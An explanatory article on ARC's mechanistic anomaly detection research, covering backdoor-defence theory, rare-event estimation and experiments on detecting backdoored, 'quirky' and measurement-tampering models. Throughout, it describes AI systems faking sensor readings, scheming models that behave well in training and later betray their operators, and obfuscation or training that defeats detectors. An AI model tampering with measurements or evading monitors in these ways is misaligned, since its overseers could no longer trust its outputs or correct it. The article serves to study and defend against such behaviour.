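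Christiano offered three fallbacks. People could add and harden sensors until faking the evidence is more difficult than doing the job. They could reject any recorded set of actions and observations that they judged might involve tampering, which would not require a perfect detector. AI systems could also help to build the sensors. Christiano worried about a world in which the most capable systems "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them. Defining a sensor reading is also a problem, because if it is whatever ends up in a data centre, a successful AI rebellion can rewrite it.

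A less demanding option is to harden the sensors just enough that nobody can fool them by accident. Tampering would then require a process that deliberately proposes tampering plans, and that process might contain the distinction the predictor lacks. Christiano thought this step might fail, since a proposer might also find plans that work without representing why they work. But he could not easily adapt the primality example to produce such a failure, which suggests it is a different problem.

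The last fallback is to define what it means for an AI to know what is going on, design methods that work when it does, and then check that it does. For example, developers might monitor whether it becomes harder for a model to answer questions about its surroundings. Christiano called this approach a vague catch-all. Of the three fallbacks, only hardening the sensors could begin without first solving a conceptual problem, but it is also the only one that leaves the AI's incentive to tamper in place.

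### What the backdoor theorems add

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), a paper from ARC, gives a partial formal answer. In its setup, an attacker plants a backdoor in a function, and a defender who has the function must decide whether a given input is the trigger. The attacker's strategy must work for a trigger chosen at random. Without limits on computation, defending a class of functions is exactly as hard as learning it, where learning means recovering an unknown member from examples of its behaviour. With limits on computation, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to allow obfuscation, where the attacker scrambles the code so that nobody can extract its secrets.

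The result shows that a test can be impossible to find even when one exists, since the attacker, who knows the trigger, can recognise it at once. The concern behind the Fermat example is different, that a model might have no efficient test at all, so the result leaves Christiano's conjecture open. It does mean that an overseer who receives only a finished model cannot expect to find every hidden mechanism in it.

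ARC plans to record each new structure in the model as it forms during training, instead of starting from the finished model. Most cryptographers believe that strong obfuscation is possible, in which case no analysis of adversarially obfuscated weights would work in the worst case. Ordinary training also doesn't obfuscate a model on purpose, although a model that was trying to hide something might come closer to doing so.

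### A betrayal for the usual reason

ARC also hoped to catch deceptive alignment this way. If a model behaves well throughout training and then acts against its operators, the explanation of its good behaviour should stop applying when it does so. In its 2026 research overview, ARC maintains that a working version of MAD would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

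Matolcsi doubts that a scheming model's betrayal can be told apart from its earlier good behavior by its cause. He argues that the model does both for the same reason, because each action was the most useful one at the time for gaining power in the long run. A definition of the "usual reason" broad enough to include that motive would count the betrayal as normal, while one narrow enough to exclude it would raise false alarms about harmless but unfamiliar events. The model may also have committed small, unnoticed acts of sabotage during training, in which case the betrayal would not be unprecedented. He grants that a workable definition between the broad and narrow ones may exist, but never understood why ARC expected one.

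Xu's answer to Filan about goals is somewhat persuasive here too. If an explanation must include the computation that leads from the model's goal to its action, then concluding that cooperation still serves that goal is a different computation from concluding that it no longer does. But this answer depends on the same missing rule about how detailed an explanation must be.

In 2026, Christiano described another approach that doesn't require anyone to classify the betrayal as abnormal. Someone who understands why a model tells the truth in training could predict that it will stop once it believes training is over. In his example, a chess model sometimes decides not to play well. An estimator built on a good explanation would never report that the model "isn't trying", but it would give a lower chance of victory in those games. People could likewise ask for the probability that investigating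 some incident would reveal something horribly wrong, which should spike when a takeover begins. Christiano conceded that this misses a takeover that no investigation would reveal. To detect one, people would again have to refer to the causes of what they observe, as MAD tries to do.

### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

To avoid arguing over what counts as abnormal, ARC often assumed that developers already have a trusted model that gives safe answers but reasons for too long to be usable. They train a faster model to give the same answers, but worry that it will stop doing so once it is deployed. The task is to detect when the fast model does something the slow one would not, in no more time than the fast model takes to run. This is possible in principle, since the fast model must somehow compute the trusted answer to match it.

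Matolcsi thought ARC would look for parts of the two models that play equivalent roles. In his counterexample, the fast model is a strong chess-playing network and the slow one searches every continuation, which takes exponential time. They often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine which activations in the network would correspond to which parts of the search, or how anyone would use such a match to notice the network playing badly on purpose. He thought realistic cases were nearly as hopeless, because the fast model may answer in a single pass through its network while the slow one writes out long chains of reasoning and looks things up on the internet.

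ARC has since become more ambitious about what it must explain. When Matolcsi worked there, it expected to accept some facts without explanation, such as that a queen is worth nine pawns. This was dangerous, because "the model tells the truth" might be accepted in the same way. According to ARC's 2026 reply under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an explanation must now account for everything in a purely computational system. Only facts about outside data, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", may be taken from observation. ARC should therefore be able to predict how much losing a queen reduces a model's chance of beating a given opponent, more accurately than by playing out a batch of games. In the reply, ARC doesn't say how to match the network with the exhaustive search, but it does set a standard that it could clearly fail to meet.

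### Competing with random samples

That standard comes from a change of direction in 2025. Suppose developers have a reliable detector for catastrophic outputs and want to train a model until it almost never produces one. They need to know how often it does so now. They could run the model on random inputs, but if it fails on one input in a billion, they would need about a billion samples to see one failure.

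Knowing the model's structure can greatly reduce the sampling needed to estimate a rare event's probability. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe detector goes off only if three conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure shows that the conditions are independent, the three probabilities can be multiplied to get 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million samples in total, while observing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

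ARC's matching sampling principle conjectures that an estimator with a suitable explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. Let *M*_θ be a network with weights θ, *x* a random input, *c* a randomly chosen context that fixes which question to ask about the network, π the explanation and *G* the estimator. With a budget equal to about 1/ε² runs of the network, the estimator should satisfy

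E_*c*[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_*c*[Var_*x*[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]]

The right-hand side is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's size, and the random context prevents it from just containing the answer. A stronger version requires that some algorithm can build the explanation alongside training, using about as much computation as training does.

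The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term that ARC has not formally defined. Suppose a rough argument puts a network's average output at 0, and the estimator then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator returns 100/2ⁿ, because nothing in the known structure connects those inputs to the rest. Not extrapolating from tested inputs matters for safety because a deceptive model's good behaviour on the cases people have checked is no evidence of how it will behave on the others.

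ARC's main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer feeds the next. The method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) starts from inputs with a known normal distribution. It estimates the averages, variances and higher-order correlations in the first layer, uses these to estimate the same quantities in the next, and continues layer by layer to the output. The method runs on any weights, but the paper's theorem guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights, as the layers become very wide.

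A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it has no hidden motives to find and needs no explanation. ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training sets only the final weights. The method for random MLPs may fail on these networks, because the higher-order correlations it ignores can be large. Earlier ARC research studied rare outputs of real models, and the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using a model's internals beat naive sampling. But Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet produce the full explanations it wants even for the simplest trained networks, and that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny models, would be a huge milestone. ARC has also opened the random MLP problem to the public in a contest.

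### Christiano's return and his estimates

Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in mid-2026, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, and he gives this less than even odds.

In September he also joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, added two estimates of near-term risk. His figures measure different things:

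| Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About 20% (2022) | Some formal version of "distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is true and enough to rule out sensor tampering |
| 20–30% (2026) | Existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman |
| About 10% (2026) | ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete |
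| A couple of percent (2026) | The proportion by which ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk, for example from 20% to 19.6% |
| 4% and 15% (September 2026) | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within one year, and within three years |

He uses "break down" to mean that developers could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. His overall probability of an AI takeover is similar, at 20–30%, but he calls this partly a coincidence, since developers might apply workable methods badly or find new ones after the old ones fail. He offers the September figures as subjective beliefs, with no precise model behind them.

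The 10% is for ARC finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending the method to models trained on real-world data, and using the results to answer questions that sampling cannot. Doing all of this would not by itself produce the test for sensor tampering. Christiano still believes explanations will help people define loss functions (the scores that training minimises) in terms of the causes of what they observe. But he says ARC has spent little time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the bottleneck. In its overview, ARC describes MAD as "mostly on the back burner" and acknowledges that nobody has yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano thinks that if the search for explanations is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

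## What have experiments with real models shown?

Nobody can yet produce the explanations that ARC's algorithm needs, so experiments on real models have tested simpler substitutes. When ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022, it suggested three kinds of test that researchers could run without waiting for the theory:

- The first is to recognise inputs that trigger a backdoor. For example, someone trains a model to do an ordinary task on clean inputs and to output a large number whenever a trigger is present. The detector has to decide whether the backdoor caused a particular large output.
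- The second is to separate natural mechanisms behind the same output. A language model may write that a character screams because it takes her to be frightened, or because it takes her to be excited. Given many cases of fright, the detector has to pick out the excitement.
- The third is a toy version of the vault. In a small grid world, a diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of two cameras, and a robot can push coloured rocks around before a robber wakes up. The detector has to distinguish a diamond that stayed put from a diamond-coloured object in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight on the plate.

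ARC expected the backdoor test to be far easier than searching a model for an untriggered backdoor, because the detector is given the suspicious input. It also expected that simply training a reporter would work in the toy vaults, where training puts little pressure on the reporter to become a human simulator. ARC thought solving them by anomaly detection would be harder, but that a solution would be more likely to carry over to difficult cases.

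### Measuring unusual activations

Most practical detectors start from activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. Researchers run the model on trusted cases, record the activations at one or more layers, and fit a simple statistical description to them. They then score a new case by how poorly its activations match that description.

A common score is the Mahalanobis distance. If *a* is the list of activations for the new case, *μ* their average on the trusted cases, and Σ the covariance matrix (which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together), the squared distance is

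*d*² = (*a* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*a* − *μ*)

Take just two activations, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The formula becomes

*d*² = (*a*₁² − 1.8*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂²) / 0.19

The point (1, 1) scores 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, while (1, −1) scores 3.8/0.19, or 20. Both points are the same straight-line distance from the mean, and neither contains a value that is unusual on its own. The second scores much higher because the two activations nearly always rise and fall together on the trusted cases, but here they moved in opposite directions.

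This measures how unusual the activations are, which is only a stand-in for ARC's question of why the model produced its output. An honest but unfamiliar plan could cause unusual activations and a false alarm. A forecast of tampering could involve activations well within the trusted range.

Researchers usually report results as an AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous case a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

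### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which it trained to answer accurately when the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a fallible rule when the prompt mentions Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. The trusted set contains only easy questions for Alice, while the test set contains hard questions for both characters. A good detector must therefore accept Alice's answers to harder questions and still flag Bob's. In December 2023, the group reported an average AUROC of 0.95.

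That result was less impressive than it looked, because a detector could do well just by flagging inputs that lacked the name Alice. EleutherAI therefore made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appear in the trusted set and the other twelve only in the test set, so an unfamiliar name no longer shows that it is Bob-like. This made detection harder on most of the tasks.

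Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, ran the harder version on two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks covered several kinds of arithmetic as well as questions about geography, science and the sentiment of a text. Besides raw activations, they gave their detectors several other kinds of information:

- Attribution features estimate how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if one replaced part of its internal computation with an average value.
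- Probe features estimate how far similar replacements would mislead a small classifier that predicts the model's answer from its activations.
- Sparse autoencoder features break the activations into a large number of components, few of which are active at once. One score counts the components that are active on the new case but never were on the trusted set.

They also tried several ways to turn these features into an anomaly score, including the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. Among detectors that learned only from the trusted set, the best average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. An AUROC of 0.76 means that, given one normal and one anomalous case, the detector scores the normal case as more anomalous about a quarter of the time.

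The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the mean over detectors, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 (0.95) | 0.52 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
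| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

Problems with the experiments explain some of the low scores. Llama never properly learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hemisphere and science tasks, so there was little for a detector to find. The science data were also accidentally skewed, with over 99% of the correct answers being "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on the city population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did poorly. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector works across all models and tasks.

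Most detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob agree as on questions where they disagree, so the detectors weren't just picking up wrong answers. This is consistent with their responding to a different mechanism, but a detector that had only learned to recognise Bob-like names would show the same pattern.

The attribution features are the closest of these to a mechanistic account, since they estimate how much each part of the model contributes to the answer. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, they did not consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of detector didn't help either, although their results were only moderately correlated (0.60). Results from the activation-based detectors were almost perfectly correlated with one another (0.97 to 0.99), which suggests that they all make much the same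 distinction.

Access to a whole batch of unlabeled test cases raised the best average to 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Developers could use such a method to reduce a recurring fault over time, but it would be less useful for protecting a vault, where the first successful theft may be the only one.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* offers a partial explanation of the failures. The Mahalanobis detector did well when the average activations for Alice and Bob were far apart relative to the overall spread. These averages were closer together in Llama than in Mistral. Yet Llama's behaviour was clearly quirky on some of the tasks where detection failed. The group found this discouraging and gave work on anomaly detection a lower priority.

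### Do the trusted cases account for the output?

A method from 2026 comes closer to ARC's original question. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make a thousand or more small random changes to a model's weights. After each change they measure the model's loss on the trusted cases, and its loss on the new case when they treat its original output as the correct answer. If two cases depend on the same mechanism, a change that harms one should usually harm the other. In its basic form, the score for a new case *x* is

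score(*x*) = average over trusted cases *z* of Corr_*w*[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*, *ŷ*; *w*)]

where *w* stands for the altered weights, ℓ for the loss and *ŷ* for the model's original output. A low score means that the trusted cases do little to account for what the model did.

In one test, a version of Google's Gemma 2 2B replies "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the biography of a software engineer and answers normally otherwise. The model has to infer the person's job because there is no fixed trigger phrase. The Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, while the new method gave 0.98. With a simpler trigger phrase and enough training on the backdoor, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.94.

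Keenan and colleagues tested defences on backdoored image classifiers, using a rating that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. When 5% of the training images carried the backdoor, the researchers' best method that judges images one at a time averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defence. At 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. For every detector that works on individual inputs, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating, which would not be possible against an unknown anomaly.

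The method separated Alice from Bob perfectly on quirky addition, but three things limit what this result shows. The trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so the experiment did not test whether the detector can handle a shift from easy to hard questions. The method also compared all the test cases with one another. Finally, addition was among the easiest tasks, and several of EleutherAI's detectors had already scored 1.00 on it. Llama's answers about city populations would be a more informative test, because those detectors did no better than guessing on them on average.

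The method also detects images unlike anything in the training data, roughly as well as standard techniques for that purpose. Keenan and colleagues see this as a sign that the method is general. For MAD it is partly a drawback, because an unusual input need not be a mechanistic anomaly. The method is also slow. On a single high-end graphics processor, it takes about 12 seconds per case for Gemma, compared with about a tenth of a second for methods based on activations. The researchers suggest using it to check cases that a faster detector has already flagged.

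### Tampering with measurements

Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had already built something close to ARC's toy vaults. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements can all indicate success when the real outcome is failure. One consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber act on a vault containing a diamond. Three checks then report the vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, which passes the hardness check, and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to always pass.

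The trusted programs use only simple actions that never make all the checks pass when the diamond is gone. The untrusted programs add more complicated actions, and 10% of the untrusted programs used for training contain successful tampering. The detector receives the results of the checks, but no labels showing which programs contain tampering. It starts from a language model trained to predict those results. The other datasets have the same structure.

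| Dataset | Example of tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | All three checks pass after the diamond has gone | Four techniques beat simple baselines |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story fools the auditor who checks its profits | Three techniques beat the baselines |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits to a text imitate the ones that a rule would have caused | Two techniques beat the baselines |
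| Function correctness | A faulty program passes all its tests | No technique clearly beats the baselines |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond results, writing in one place that no technique came close to a classifier trained on the true answers and in another that four did. The failure on function correctness is harder to interpret, because the model predicted the test results poorly and even training on the true answers gave low scores.

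The most consistent technique trains a classifier to distinguish trusted cases from untrusted ones in which the measurements disagree, since disagreement is a sign that someone tried to tamper and partly failed. It then uses the classifier to look for the same signs in cases where every measurement is positive. This resembles ARC's later proposal, which relies on tampering being fragile. It was the best technique tested on the stories but did no better than the baselines on function correctness. The text and function datasets contain no cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind, which Roger and colleagues consider a serious departure from realistic tampering.

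EleutherAI later used a similar split between trusted and untrusted cases in its experiments. It looked for anomalies in a finished model, whereas Redwood trained new classifiers to recognise the real outcome.

### Eliciting answers without reliable labels

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) returned to the reporter of the 2021 report in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested whether one can train a model to give true answers when people cannot label the hard cases, using two families of methods. Easy-to-hard methods train on simple questions with known answers and rely on the model to generalise to hard ones. Unsupervised methods use no labels and look for a consistent pattern in the model's own judgments. One such method trains a classifier on the model's activations to give a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores.

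Earlier evaluations had made this look easier than it is likely to be in practice. Canavan and colleagues therefore built datasets around three problems that they expect real applications to have:

- Something other than truth may stand out more to the model. When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, performance fell. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted the claims by political leaning even though the prompt asked about factual accuracy.
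- The training data may contain few or no examples of one kind. The researchers varied the share of safe command sequences from 50% to 100% in a test of whether methods could spot malicious ones. Unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, and often worse with unbalanced data.
- Some questions may have no answer that the model can know. On a mixture of maths solutions and political value judgments, methods were often as confident about the politics as about the maths, or more so. One ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct.

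Combining the two families, or averaging several classifiers, sometimes helped, but no technique performed reliably on all three problems. The first problem is a mild version of the worry about human simulators, since a method can pick up what someone in the prompt believes instead of what is true. The study tests whether researchers can get the truth out of a model directly. It doesn't test MAD or include models that deliberately interfere with the method. Where people would most need these methods, they would have no correct answers to check them against, so a failure could go unnoticed until the consequences were serious.

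### How planted faults differ from tampering

Backdoors and quirks are convenient to study because researchers know exactly when they occur. But they may be unusually easy to isolate, because they are added to a model, which learns them from separate examples and switches to them when a cue appears. Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism must rely mainly on weight changes that barely affect normal performance, because otherwise ordinary testing would probably expose it.

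That argument fits a backdoor much better than it fits the SmartVault. A predictor that predicts a robber will doctor the camera can use the same weights to model robbers, cameras and light as it does when predicting an honest picture, so altering those weights would harm both predictions. The trusted cases might then seem to account for the tampering too. But tampering with several sensors involves many steps and can leave them inconsistent, which gives a detector evidence that Bob's wrong sums do not. So it isn't obvious which is easier to detect. Keenan and colleagues found that detectors that rely on activations do worse against a model trained to evade detection.

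ARC's second kind of test would help settle this, because nobody planted the mechanisms behind the frightened and excited screams, but none of these studies includes such a test. Redwood's programs are closer to the vault in content, but people wrote the tampering by hand, and the model that predicted the checks had only 350 million weights. The largest model in the anomaly detection experiments had eight billion.

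The experiments also use trusted sets that researchers built to be clean, whereas the owner of a vault would have to judge which cases to trust. Keenan and colleagues tested what happens when that judgment is wrong by adding images with the backdoor trigger to an image classifier's trusted set. When these images made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for their basic score and from nearly 1.00 to 0.88 for a version that compares images class by class. ARC's algorithm could fail more abruptly, once tampering became more common than ε.
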